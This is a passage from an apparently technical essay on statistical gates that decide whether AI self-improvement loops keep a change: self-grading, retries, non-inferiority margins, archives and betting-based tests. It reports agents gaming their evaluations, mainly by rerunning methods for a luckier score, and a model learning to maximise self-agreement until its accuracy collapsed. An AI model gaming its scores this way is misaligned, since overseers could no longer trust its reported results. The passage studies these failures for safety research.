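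Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of those 18 right.

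Human judgement is also an unreliable standard here. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgements were counted, and rose further when a wide gap in scores was also required. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the raters had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither the raters nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. No experiment showed which proposals would have worked, so a model that disagreed with the raters could sometimes have been right.

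A loop can easily reduce some of these biases by judging each pair in both orders and leaving out information that distracts the judge. Checking whether a judge is good enough for a particular task still requires a sample of cases that people have already decided.

### A system's agreement with itself

The easiest check is to ask a model the same question many times and compare its answers. This often works for mathematics, because different mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers. If nine of 16 attempts give 42 and the other seven all differ, 42 is probably correct. But agreement shows only that an answer is stable, and a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it just as consistently.

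A related method has the model grade its own answers and keep the ones it rates highly. This helps only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of that advantage the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy after selecting by the model's own ratings − accuracy before

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the answers it rates highly are 66% correct, the gap is six percentage points. That is 15% of the 40 points the model could still gain, and Song and colleagues call this percentage the relative gap. The relative gap can be negative. The table shows some of their results for one family of models on school mathematics problems. In one rating method the model labels an answer correct or incorrect, and in the other it reasons first and then gives a score.

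| Qwen-1.5 model size (parameters) | Relative gap, simple label | Relative gap, reasoning then score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7.46% | 1.84% |
| 14 billion | −6.09% | 1.69% |
| 32 billion | −2.30% | 1.84% |
| 72 billion | 4.61% | 2.47% |

With simple labels, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models tended to prefer their worse answers, so selecting by their ratings would have made the results worse. These are old models, and newer ones are far better at mathematics, but a loop's designer still can't assume that self-grading helps. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual trivia, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a date can't recognise the right one, whereas checking a calculation can be easier than doing it. When they repeated the cycle of grading and retraining, the gap mostly disappeared within two or three rounds.

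Training a model to agree with itself can eventually destroy its accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same question. At first this improved the model's reasoning, because the majority was usually right. With longer training, the model learned to maximise agreement instead, and its accuracy collapsed. The reward allows this because even a model that answers "0" to every question always matches its own majority and earns full reward.

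A similar problem arises when each candidate grades its own work. Suppose the incumbent approves 70% of its answers, and the candidate gives the same answers but grades more leniently and approves 80%. A greedy gate would keep the candidate, although its answers are no better. Freezing the judge prevents this error. But a frozen judge can still be wrong, and detecting that requires outside evidence, such as a regular sample of questions with known answers.

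### Retries

Even a fairly accurate check becomes weak if the proposer can keep trying. Suppose a check catches 80% of changes that introduce falsehoods, and the proposer has five attempts at a task that it can't do truthfully. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the check catches all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that a bad change gets through is therefore:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

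With ten attempts, the risk of accepting at least one false change is 89%. To keep that risk below 5% over five attempts, the check would have to catch about 99% of false changes.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the proposer resubmits the same text to a check that always gives the same verdict, retrying doesn't help. If the proposer can read the reasons for each rejection and reword the false claim until the check accepts it, the risk may be well above 67%.

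Retries do less damage when the proposer can also produce true outputs. Suppose half of its attempts are true and the check passes all of those. If the loop stops at the first pass, about 17% of the changes it accepts will contain a falsehood, however many attempts it allows. So a limit on retries matters most for tasks that may be impossible, where the loop can only accept a false answer or return none.

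Agents in Chen and colleagues' study exploited retries without being told to. A monitor and a follow-up review identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same method again in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky re-run reached the top three of its leaderboard, but the researchers did not report any of the 39 methods as a result.

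### Automated alignment researchers

The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, is also the best evidence that a loop can improve truthfulness when it can measure truthfulness. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents had the names of the benchmarks but not the test questions.

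For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 33%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

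The best methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and on almost every version of Petri, an audit in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and grades the replies. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

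The comparison with humans is less fair than it looks. The 28 researchers couldn't test and revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, so it benefited from luck. The hidden benchmarks and Petri audits are better evidence that the improvements were real.

The loop also had a gate meant to protect general ability, but the gate let some damage through. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 test prompts for instruction-following, the gate could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every method passed. Any one of those drops might be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way, even though some of the methods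 started from the same model.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the model trained on the best set scored 65% on a Petri-based measure of alignment. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Unlike in the main experiments, the loop was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was not an independent check.

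An earlier Anthropic project, described in *Automated alignment researchers*, also had the advantage of one clear metric. Its agents closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct labels. The work took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000.

Experimental feedback helps explain the contrast with *TASTE*. The alignment agents could try a bad idea, see a poor score and move on, whereas the judges in *TASTE* had to predict which idea was better without running anything. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement with experimental feedback. Models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, a separate agent ran them, and the models used the results to choose what to do next. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the uncertainty was wide (between 1.15 and 4.4 times as efficient).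 The two benchmarks test different models on different tasks, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. But a loop's decisions are much more reliable when an experiment can show that the judge was wrong.

Some important questions, such as whether a future AI system is safe, don't give the loop feedback on whether its answer is true. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents' work on estimating that safety could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent deliberately sabotages it. A benchmark for deception can't settle whether the system is safe, because it measures only the kinds of deception its designers thought to include.

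### Scores from a single run

Another weakness of truth scores for long reports is that the same agent may write a better report on one run than on the next. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) gives four coding agents data from 40 published scientific studies, without the conclusions, and asks them to make discoveries from it. A fixed language model checks each claimed discovery against 29 requirements. It looks for evidence in the code the agent ran and the files it produced, and gives no credit for tests the agent merely recommends. Each claim that the agent's own results clearly contradict lowers the score by five points, up to a total of ten.

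The four agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned 78% to 81% of the points for evidence that a reader could trace from data to claim, but only 11% to 16% for control tests and 9% to 14% for robustness checks. Their reports usually matched their logs, but the agents rarely tried to rule out other explanations. All four ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode off, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

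Each agent attempted each task only once, and the benchmark's developers warn that the ranking is not statistically reliable. The published confidence intervals account for differences between tasks, but not between repeated attempts at the same task. A greedy gate would still select the agent that scored 60.3.

Suppose an agent's score on a given task has a standard deviation of six points from run to run. If two identical agents each run 40 tasks once, a particular one of them will lead by 1.9 points or more on average score about 8% of the time. With four runs per task, this falls to about 0.3%. Four runs take four times as much compute, and they reduce only random noise. If the judge consistently scores a certain kind of false claim too highly, repeating the evaluation will repeat that error and make the wrong result look more certain.

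## Which earlier version should a change be compared with?

A gate compares each candidate with a baseline, a version whose score the candidate must match or beat. The baseline can be the version the run started from, the current version (the incumbent), or every version approved so far. It can also be a control, a copy of the incumbent that gets the same extra training as the candidate but not the change under test.

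Most loops compare a change with the current version. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), a system that repeatedly retrains a language model, scores each newly trained model on the same validation tasks and under the same conditions as the current one. This comparison is enough to decide whether to switch models in a given round, but it doesn't measure how much the system has improved since the start, because the baseline changes each time a new model is accepted.

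Comparing with the original measures total progress, which can be disappointing. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. The researchers had a blind judge choose between answers generated with the old and new prompts, and counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Each model started with an empty prompt, so the first comparison was with its default behaviour. The self-written prompt won 9 of 16 such comparisons. If each prompt were equally likely to win, a result at least this good would occur about 40% of the time, so there is little evidence that these rewrites beat having no prompt.

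A control matters when the candidate differs from the incumbent in more than the change being tested. Suppose an incumbent scores 60%, and a candidate trained for another ten hours with a new method scores 62%. The control is the incumbent trained for another ten hours with the old method. If the control scores 63%, the extra training raised the candidate's score, and the new method made the gain smaller. The candidate is still better than the incumbent, but the log shouldn't record the new method as a success.

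A control requires a second training run in every round. *Autoresearch* avoids this extra run because every version trains from scratch for the same five minutes. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) also avoids it because its models edit their weights directly, without training. A model can test up to four saved edits side by side against the unedited version, using the same problems and random seeds, which removes some of the chance differences between them.

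### The non-inferiority margin

A gate that required a gain on every measure would block many useful changes. For example, a cancer test that finds many more tumours may also raise a few more false alarms, and most doctors would still want it. The *non-inferiority margin*, written ε, is the largest loss in performance that a gate allows in a candidate.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, build the margin into a definition of an acceptable update. Let mₖ(f) be the performance of version f on measure k, with higher values better. A new version f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if:

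mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k, and

mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one measure

Say the margin is 0.05, so a candidate may lose up to that much on each of two measures. A candidate that loses 0.04 on one and gains 0.01 on the other is acceptable, but a loss of 0.06 on either measure rules it out, regardless of its gain on the other.

The gate has to estimate these values from data, and its null hypothesis is that the candidate is not acceptable. Suppose a candidate scores one percentage point below the baseline, and the confidence interval for the true difference runs from −4 to +2 points. The whole interval lies above the −5 margin, so the candidate passes. With fewer test cases, the interval might run from −7 to +5, and the candidate would fail because the interval extends below −5.

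A small test set therefore makes a non-inferiority test stricter, whereas it made the capability gate in Chen and colleagues' alignment study more lenient.

### How acceptable updates add up

Feng and colleagues wrote about medical software that learns from patient data. One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It flagged 87% of patients who had a blockage (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of those who didn't (its specificity). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved such programs only in locked form, so an update needed its own review. In 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers agree on a testing procedure in advance and then release any update that passed it.

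This is a keep-or-revert loop in which a company proposes the changes. Feng and colleagues assumed that the company might propose anything, including harmful changes. Drug regulators already knew one danger of such a scheme, called *bio-creep*, in which approved drugs can get steadily worse because each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

For example, suppose a program starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the margin is 0.05. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

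| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable against the previous version? | Acceptable against the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No |

After 20 updates, each measure has fallen by 0.025 ten times and risen by 0.0125 ten times, for a net fall of 0.125. The program now misses 22.5% of ill patients instead of 10%, although each update was acceptable.

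Every test result here was correct, so more data would not prevent the decline. More data would probably speed it up, because a larger sample makes it easier to show that an update's loss is within the margin. Comparing each update with the original stops the decline at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures.

If the gate compares each candidate only with its predecessor, n accepted updates can together lower one measure by almost nε, as long as another measure rises slightly each time. Comparing each candidate with the original instead limits the total loss on any measure to ε.

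### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity and 50 runs of each simulation.

- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Reset* tests each update against the last approved version, at an error level of 0.05.
- *Baseline* tests each update against the original version, at the same error level.
- *BAC*, short for "bad approval count", requires an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far.
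- *BABR*, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", has the same requirement but tolerates more risk once the software has clearly improved.
- *Fixed* keeps the original version and approves nothing else.

An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest. BAC also has an error budget, which here limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 time points.

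In the first simulation, the company submitted updates over 200 time points. The updates were like those in the example above, each acceptable when compared with the current version. The gate received data on 200 new patients at first, and ten more at each later point. In the table, the number of bad approvals is an average over runs, taken at the worst stretch of 15 time points, and the number of versions includes the original.

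| Policy | Bad approvals | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 1.18 | 9.86 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 2.22 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| BAC | 0.00 | 1.96 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
| BABR | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| Fixed | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.788 | 0.787 |

Reset lost about 0.07 on both measures. Blind is missing from the table because it always ended with a useless program. The other policies usually approved one harmless trade-off and then stopped, as expected from the worked example.

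Once the software has improved, the original version becomes too easy to beat. If the original scores 0.70 on both measures and the current version 0.80, a candidate that scores 0.71 on both still beats the original, so the gate can accept it and lose nearly all the progress. From this simulation alone, the original looks like a safe baseline, and a manufacturer could also defend it on legal grounds, since new software only has to beat care without the software.

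This happened in the second simulation, where the proposed updates improved for 15 time points, then alternated between declining for ten time points and improving for ten, until time point 100.

| Policy | Bad approvals | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 15.00 | 99.00 | 0.711 | 0.762 |
| Baseline | 6.30 | 43.36 | 0.749 | 0.766 |
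| Reset | 0.02 | 3.74 | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| BAC | 0.00 | 2.94 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| BABR | 0.00 | 2.92 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| Fixed | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.697 | 0.697 |

Reset did best, although it was the worst policy in the first simulation. Baseline did hardly better than approving every update. Reset compares each update with the latest version, so it catches updates that are worse on both measures. It is vulnerable when every update improves at least one measure.

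Requiring an update to be acceptable against every approved version deals with both problems. Comparing it with the original limits the total loss, and comparing it with the best version so far protects later gains. BAC compares the update with each version from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. In a loop with a fixed validation set, the extra comparisons can take little compute, because the gate can store each old version's result on each task instead of running the version again.

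The main drawback of Reset and BAC is that they delay good updates. In another simulation, every update improved both measures by 4%, so the best policy was to approve them all. Averaged over the run, Blind raised specificity from 0.682 to 0.790. Reset achieved about four-fifths of that gain and BAC about two-thirds. The delay mattered less in the long run when a company kept retraining the same kind of model on increasing amounts of data. BAC then reached a final specificity of 0.954, against 0.958 for Blind, because the company eventually proposed an improvement large enough for any policy to detect. BAC's average over the run was still lower, at 0.858 against Blind's 0.928.

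### When conditions change

All these policies use past results to predict future performance. In the last simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average than the approved one, but every version's performance rose and fell over time. BAC still made few bad approvals when the versions rose and fell together, but when different versions performed best at different times, it approved ones that only looked better at that moment. Its final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the original, and its average over the run was 0.687, compared with 0.712.

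Keeping the original model can also be unsafe, because a model can get worse as its patients or users change. Feng (2020) found in a follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, that the ranking of fixed policies depended on how the data changed. Repeated testing did well when the data stayed stable and badly when the data shifted each time a new version was approved.

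Feng's method runs several approval policies at once and gives more weight to those whose models have recently made smaller errors. It can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. Under assumptions about how fast the data can change, the average loss can't exceed that fixed loss plus a margin.

Feng tested the new method on predicting hospital deaths, using records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. The original model's average error rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Approving every quarterly update without testing gave the lowest average error, 0.075, because the retrained models were usually better, though a regulator could not have known that in advance. The new method and repeated testing both gave about 0.08. On a data set of Yelp reviews, repeated testing did best and the new method came close.

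An overnight loop with a fixed validation set can reuse its old versions' scores while it runs, but a loop that keeps updating a product in use needs to rescore its old versions on recent data.

### What a single incumbent does to the search

A loop must choose which version to use and which version to modify next. A greedy gate picks the incumbent for both, so it never builds on a version that scored slightly worse.

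*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* followed the effect of this rule over ten weeks and about 100 changes to an image-recognition network. The first accepted change produced 79.5% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Progress then slowed sharply, as the first 42 experiments show:

| Experiments | Share of changes kept | Average gain per kept change (percentage points) |
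|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 |

In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, the agent kept two of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. After the second success, its next five proposals were small variations on the winning design, and all failed. The agent recommended a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, but its next proposal was another variation. In the second and third phases, it started every experiment from the current champion and never returned to a discarded branch.

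According to the study, most of this caution comes from the commit-or-discard rule, which amounts to greedy hill-climbing. The search can get stuck at a design that no single change improves, even if a far better design exists. It can also miss changes that help only in combination. If two changes each lower accuracy by one point on their own but together raise it by four, an agent that tests one change at a time will revert both.

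Some evidence suggests that the workflow is to blame. When the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to edit code, the share of proposals that changed code and not just settings rose from 5% to 76%, even though the model stayed the same. But several instructions changed at once, and the study covers only one run. Other habits seemed to come from the model. For instance, after a bold idea failed, the agent made safe proposals for several rounds, even when its instructions allowed another bold one.

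Some accepted changes also stopped being improvements when the task changed. The agent had removed drop-path, a technique that randomly skips parts of a network during training, and gained 0.46 points on CIFAR-10. With a larger network and a harder set of images, the same removal lowered the score by 0.60 points. The agent had carried over its old settings without checking them, and a person had to tell it to retune them. A loop could avoid this by recording the conditions under which each change helped and retesting the change when those conditions no longer hold.

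The study suggests keeping several champions at once, sometimes returning to an earlier branch, and requiring a completely new idea every few rounds. It did not test these suggestions.

### An archive instead of one incumbent

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent built by Zhang and colleagues, was an earlier attempt to avoid the same problem. It keeps an *archive* of versions instead of a single current version. In each round it picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. About half of the children in the main run qualified.

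The chance of picking a version as a parent is proportional to:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the version's benchmark score, between 0 and 1, and n is the number of its working children. The first factor is larger for versions with high scores, and the second is larger for versions the system has rarely extended. A version that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a version that scores 20% and has no children. Every version that scores below 100% keeps some chance of selection, however many children it has.

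After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full Polyglot benchmark, the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because the system had chosen its best agent partly for its score on those 50 tasks.

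They also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The no-archive version always modified its latest working descendant, even after a fall in score. It had no gate on performance, so its result isn't evidence against keep-or-revert loops. The fair comparison for a greedy gate is the second row, where the system always modified its best version. The full system, with its archive, scored about ten points higher than that version on SWE-bench Verified and eight points higher on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the table gives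 only one figure for each alternative.

An archive can help by keeping lower-scoring versions that lead to better ones later. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a greedy gate would have reverted both.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) re-analysed these runs and found that the average edit changed the score very little. In the full system, a child scored on average 1.1 points higher than its parent, over 39 edits with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The standard error of that average is about 1.2 points, so the true average effect could be zero. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

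Selection can still produce progress when the typical edit doesn't raise the score. Some children were much better than their parents and others much worse, and if one parent scored ten points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. Picking good parents therefore raised later scores. In the run without an archive, which did not select by score, the average change was 0.1 points.

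### Choosing a version for its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine still picks high-scoring parents more often, on the assumption that a better coder will also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's score only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do.

Their alternative is to judge an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate pools every test that any member of the clade has taken:

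clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 27, 28 and 26. Agent B passes 24, and its children pass 33, 31 and 32. A passes more tests than B, but its clade score is lower (46% against 50%), so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to modify B again.

The system chooses a clade by *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random plausible success rate for each clade, given its record, and picks the highest draw. It does this instead of taking the highest clade score because a clade with few tests may look good or bad by luck. Such clades have a wide range of plausible rates, so the system sometimes picks them. It uses a similar draw from each agent's own record to decide which agent to test next. When the search ends, it also uses the agents' own records to choose which one to return, so the agent it returns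 may not be the best one to build on.

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the measure each system uses to choose parents and the best score among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. To avoid circularity, they left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade score. SICA, in the table below, is an earlier coding agent that always builds on its best version. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

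| System and its guide | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade score | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade score predicted better in every column, but its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small. The three systems also predicted different outcomes, because each made predictions about the agents in its own search. Part of the clade score's advantage may come from averaging more test results.

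Theory supports looking at descendants. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by everything that could follow from it. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where only the final agent matters and tests are repeatable, knowing the true expected result of each clade would be enough to reproduce that machine's decisions. The clade score is only a rough estimate of that expected result.

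In a direct comparison, all three systems started from the same agent and were allowed 800 task evaluations each. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent scored 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. The top two scores differ by only two tasks. The difference in computing time was much clearer: the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can run many steps in parallel and stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

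Later systems have mostly changed how they use the archive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lineages handled the same task before it proposes an edit. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure that proposes modifications and includes a control run in which that procedure stays fixed.

Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, which raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the original and final agents on 207 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that the search had never used. The original agent scored 34.8% and the final agent 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points compared with 8.2 on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same language model, solving one problem fewer than the final agent.

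## How often is a kept change only a lucky one?

Suppose a loop uses 40 tasks to test a change that makes the system neither better nor worse. The old and new versions get the same result on 32 tasks. Each version is equally likely to win each of the other eight, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. The new version wins five or more tasks in 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 of those outcomes, so a greedy gate, which keeps any change that raises the score, keeps this one about 36% of the time. Over 30 such rounds, it keeps about 11 worthless changes, with an average apparent gain of about three tasks, or 7.5 percentage points, each.

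With 400 tasks and 80 discordant pairs, the 36% rises to 46%, because exact ties become rarer. But a larger validation set makes the false gains smaller and stops more of the changes that do real damage. If a change wins only 40% of discordant pairs, a greedy gate keeps it 17% of the time with eight pairs and about 3% of the time with 80.

The figure of 11 is based on the assumption that luck in one round doesn't affect the next. If the loop reuses the same tasks and the incumbent always gives the same answers, an incumbent that was kept by luck retains its inflated score, which makes it harder for the next worthless change to beat. If the answers vary from run to run and the gate retests the incumbent each time, the lucky score doesn't carry over, and false commits continue.

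### The optimizer's curse

Luck matters more when the proposer writes several candidates and the gate keeps the one with the highest score. Even if each score is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest score is too high on average, because the candidate that gets it was usually lucky as well as good. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out its size. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e that of the measurement error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, then:

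average overstatement of the winner = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen. With 40 tasks and eight discordant pairs, e is about seven percentage points. If the candidates' true effects differ by about two points, the best of four will seem 7.5 points better than the average candidate, but about seven of those points are luck. With sixteen candidates, luck accounts for 12 points.

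A single candidate can mislead in the same way, because the loop records a gain only when the candidate passes. A change that is really seven points worse, measured with an error of seven points, passes a greedy gate 16% of the time. When it does, the recorded gain averages almost four points.

Hu and Tang tested this on loops in which Alibaba's open Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the current instruction on 600 held-out tasks. One experiment started with an instruction that was already good. The tasks were to classify questions (TREC) and messages from bank customers (Banking77). The table shows average gains over four runs, in percentage points.

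| Task | Validation tasks | Gain the loop reported | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, had the same problem. With 16 validation tasks, its reported gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

Other loops also keep many changes that do harm. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model edited its own weights. The gate used two batches of 32 practice questions and kept an edit if it added at least one correct answer in total without lowering the score on either batch. More than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on questions the gate had not used. With batches of 128 and a required gain of three correct answers, a third of such rounds still lowered accuracy on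 the harder of two sets of mathematics problems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a greedy gate that accepted a new stopping rule which raised the validation score but lowered held-out performance.

### Paired comparison

A gate can reduce the noise without running more tests by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose the incumbent solves 50% of tasks and the candidate is equally good. If each attempts a different set of 40 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, partly because one set may be easier. If both attempt the same 40 tasks, and eight of those are solved by only one version, the standard deviation is seven points.

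The gate can then apply the coin-toss test to the wins and losses. In *Regimes* (2026), a study of an improvement loop on a long-term memory benchmark, one set of fresh questions gave ten wins and two losses. A fair coin gives at least ten heads in twelve tosses about 2% of the time, so that result is fairly convincing. Seven wins and two losses would be less convincing, because a coin does at least that well about 9% of the time.

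The usual version of this test fixes the number of tasks in advance, and its error rate no longer holds if the gate stops as soon as the result looks good. Suppose a gate checks a worthless candidate after five discordant pairs and accepts it if it wins all five, which happens 3.1% of the time. Otherwise, the gate checks again after eight pairs and accepts the candidate if it has won at least seven, which would happen 3.5% of the time if this were the only check. Together, the two checks accept the candidate 5.1% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit, and every further check raises that rate. But fixing the number of tasks wastes money on candidates that are obviously good.

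### Testing by betting

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, avoids this with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that the gate may check at any time without raising the error rate. It works like a gambler's wealth:

1. The gate starts each candidate with a wealth of 1.
2. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same task, and ignores the task if both succeed or both fail.
3. If the candidate wins, the gate multiplies the wealth by 1.5. If the candidate loses, it multiplies the wealth by 0.5.
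4. If the wealth reaches 20, the gate keeps the candidate at once. If the tasks run out first, it reverts.

For example, after two wins and a loss, the wealth is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so eight are enough.

For a worthless candidate each bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. If many gamblers made these bets and stopped when they reached 20, their average wealth would stay at 1. At most one in twenty of them could reach 20, because otherwise those gamblers alone would push the average above 1. So a worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted, however often the results are checked. This result is called Ville's inequality. For another error level α, the target is 1/α.

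Because PACE allows stopping early, it needs more wins than a test that fixes the number of discordant pairs in advance. The table compares the wins each test needs at the 5% level.

| Losses | Wins needed, fixed number of pairs | Wins needed, PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |

If a candidate truly wins 70% of discordant pairs but only eight pairs are available, PACE accepts it about 6% of the time and the fixed test accepts it 26% of the time.

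ZayxShawn acknowledges that small gains need many pairs, but more pairs don't always help. The gate always bets half its wealth, so its wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of discordant pairs. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but the gate will usually reject it even with unlimited tasks, because the gate's wealth tends to shrink. Betting a fifth of the wealth instead would typically get such a candidate accepted after about 150 discordant pairs.

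### What the PACE experiments found

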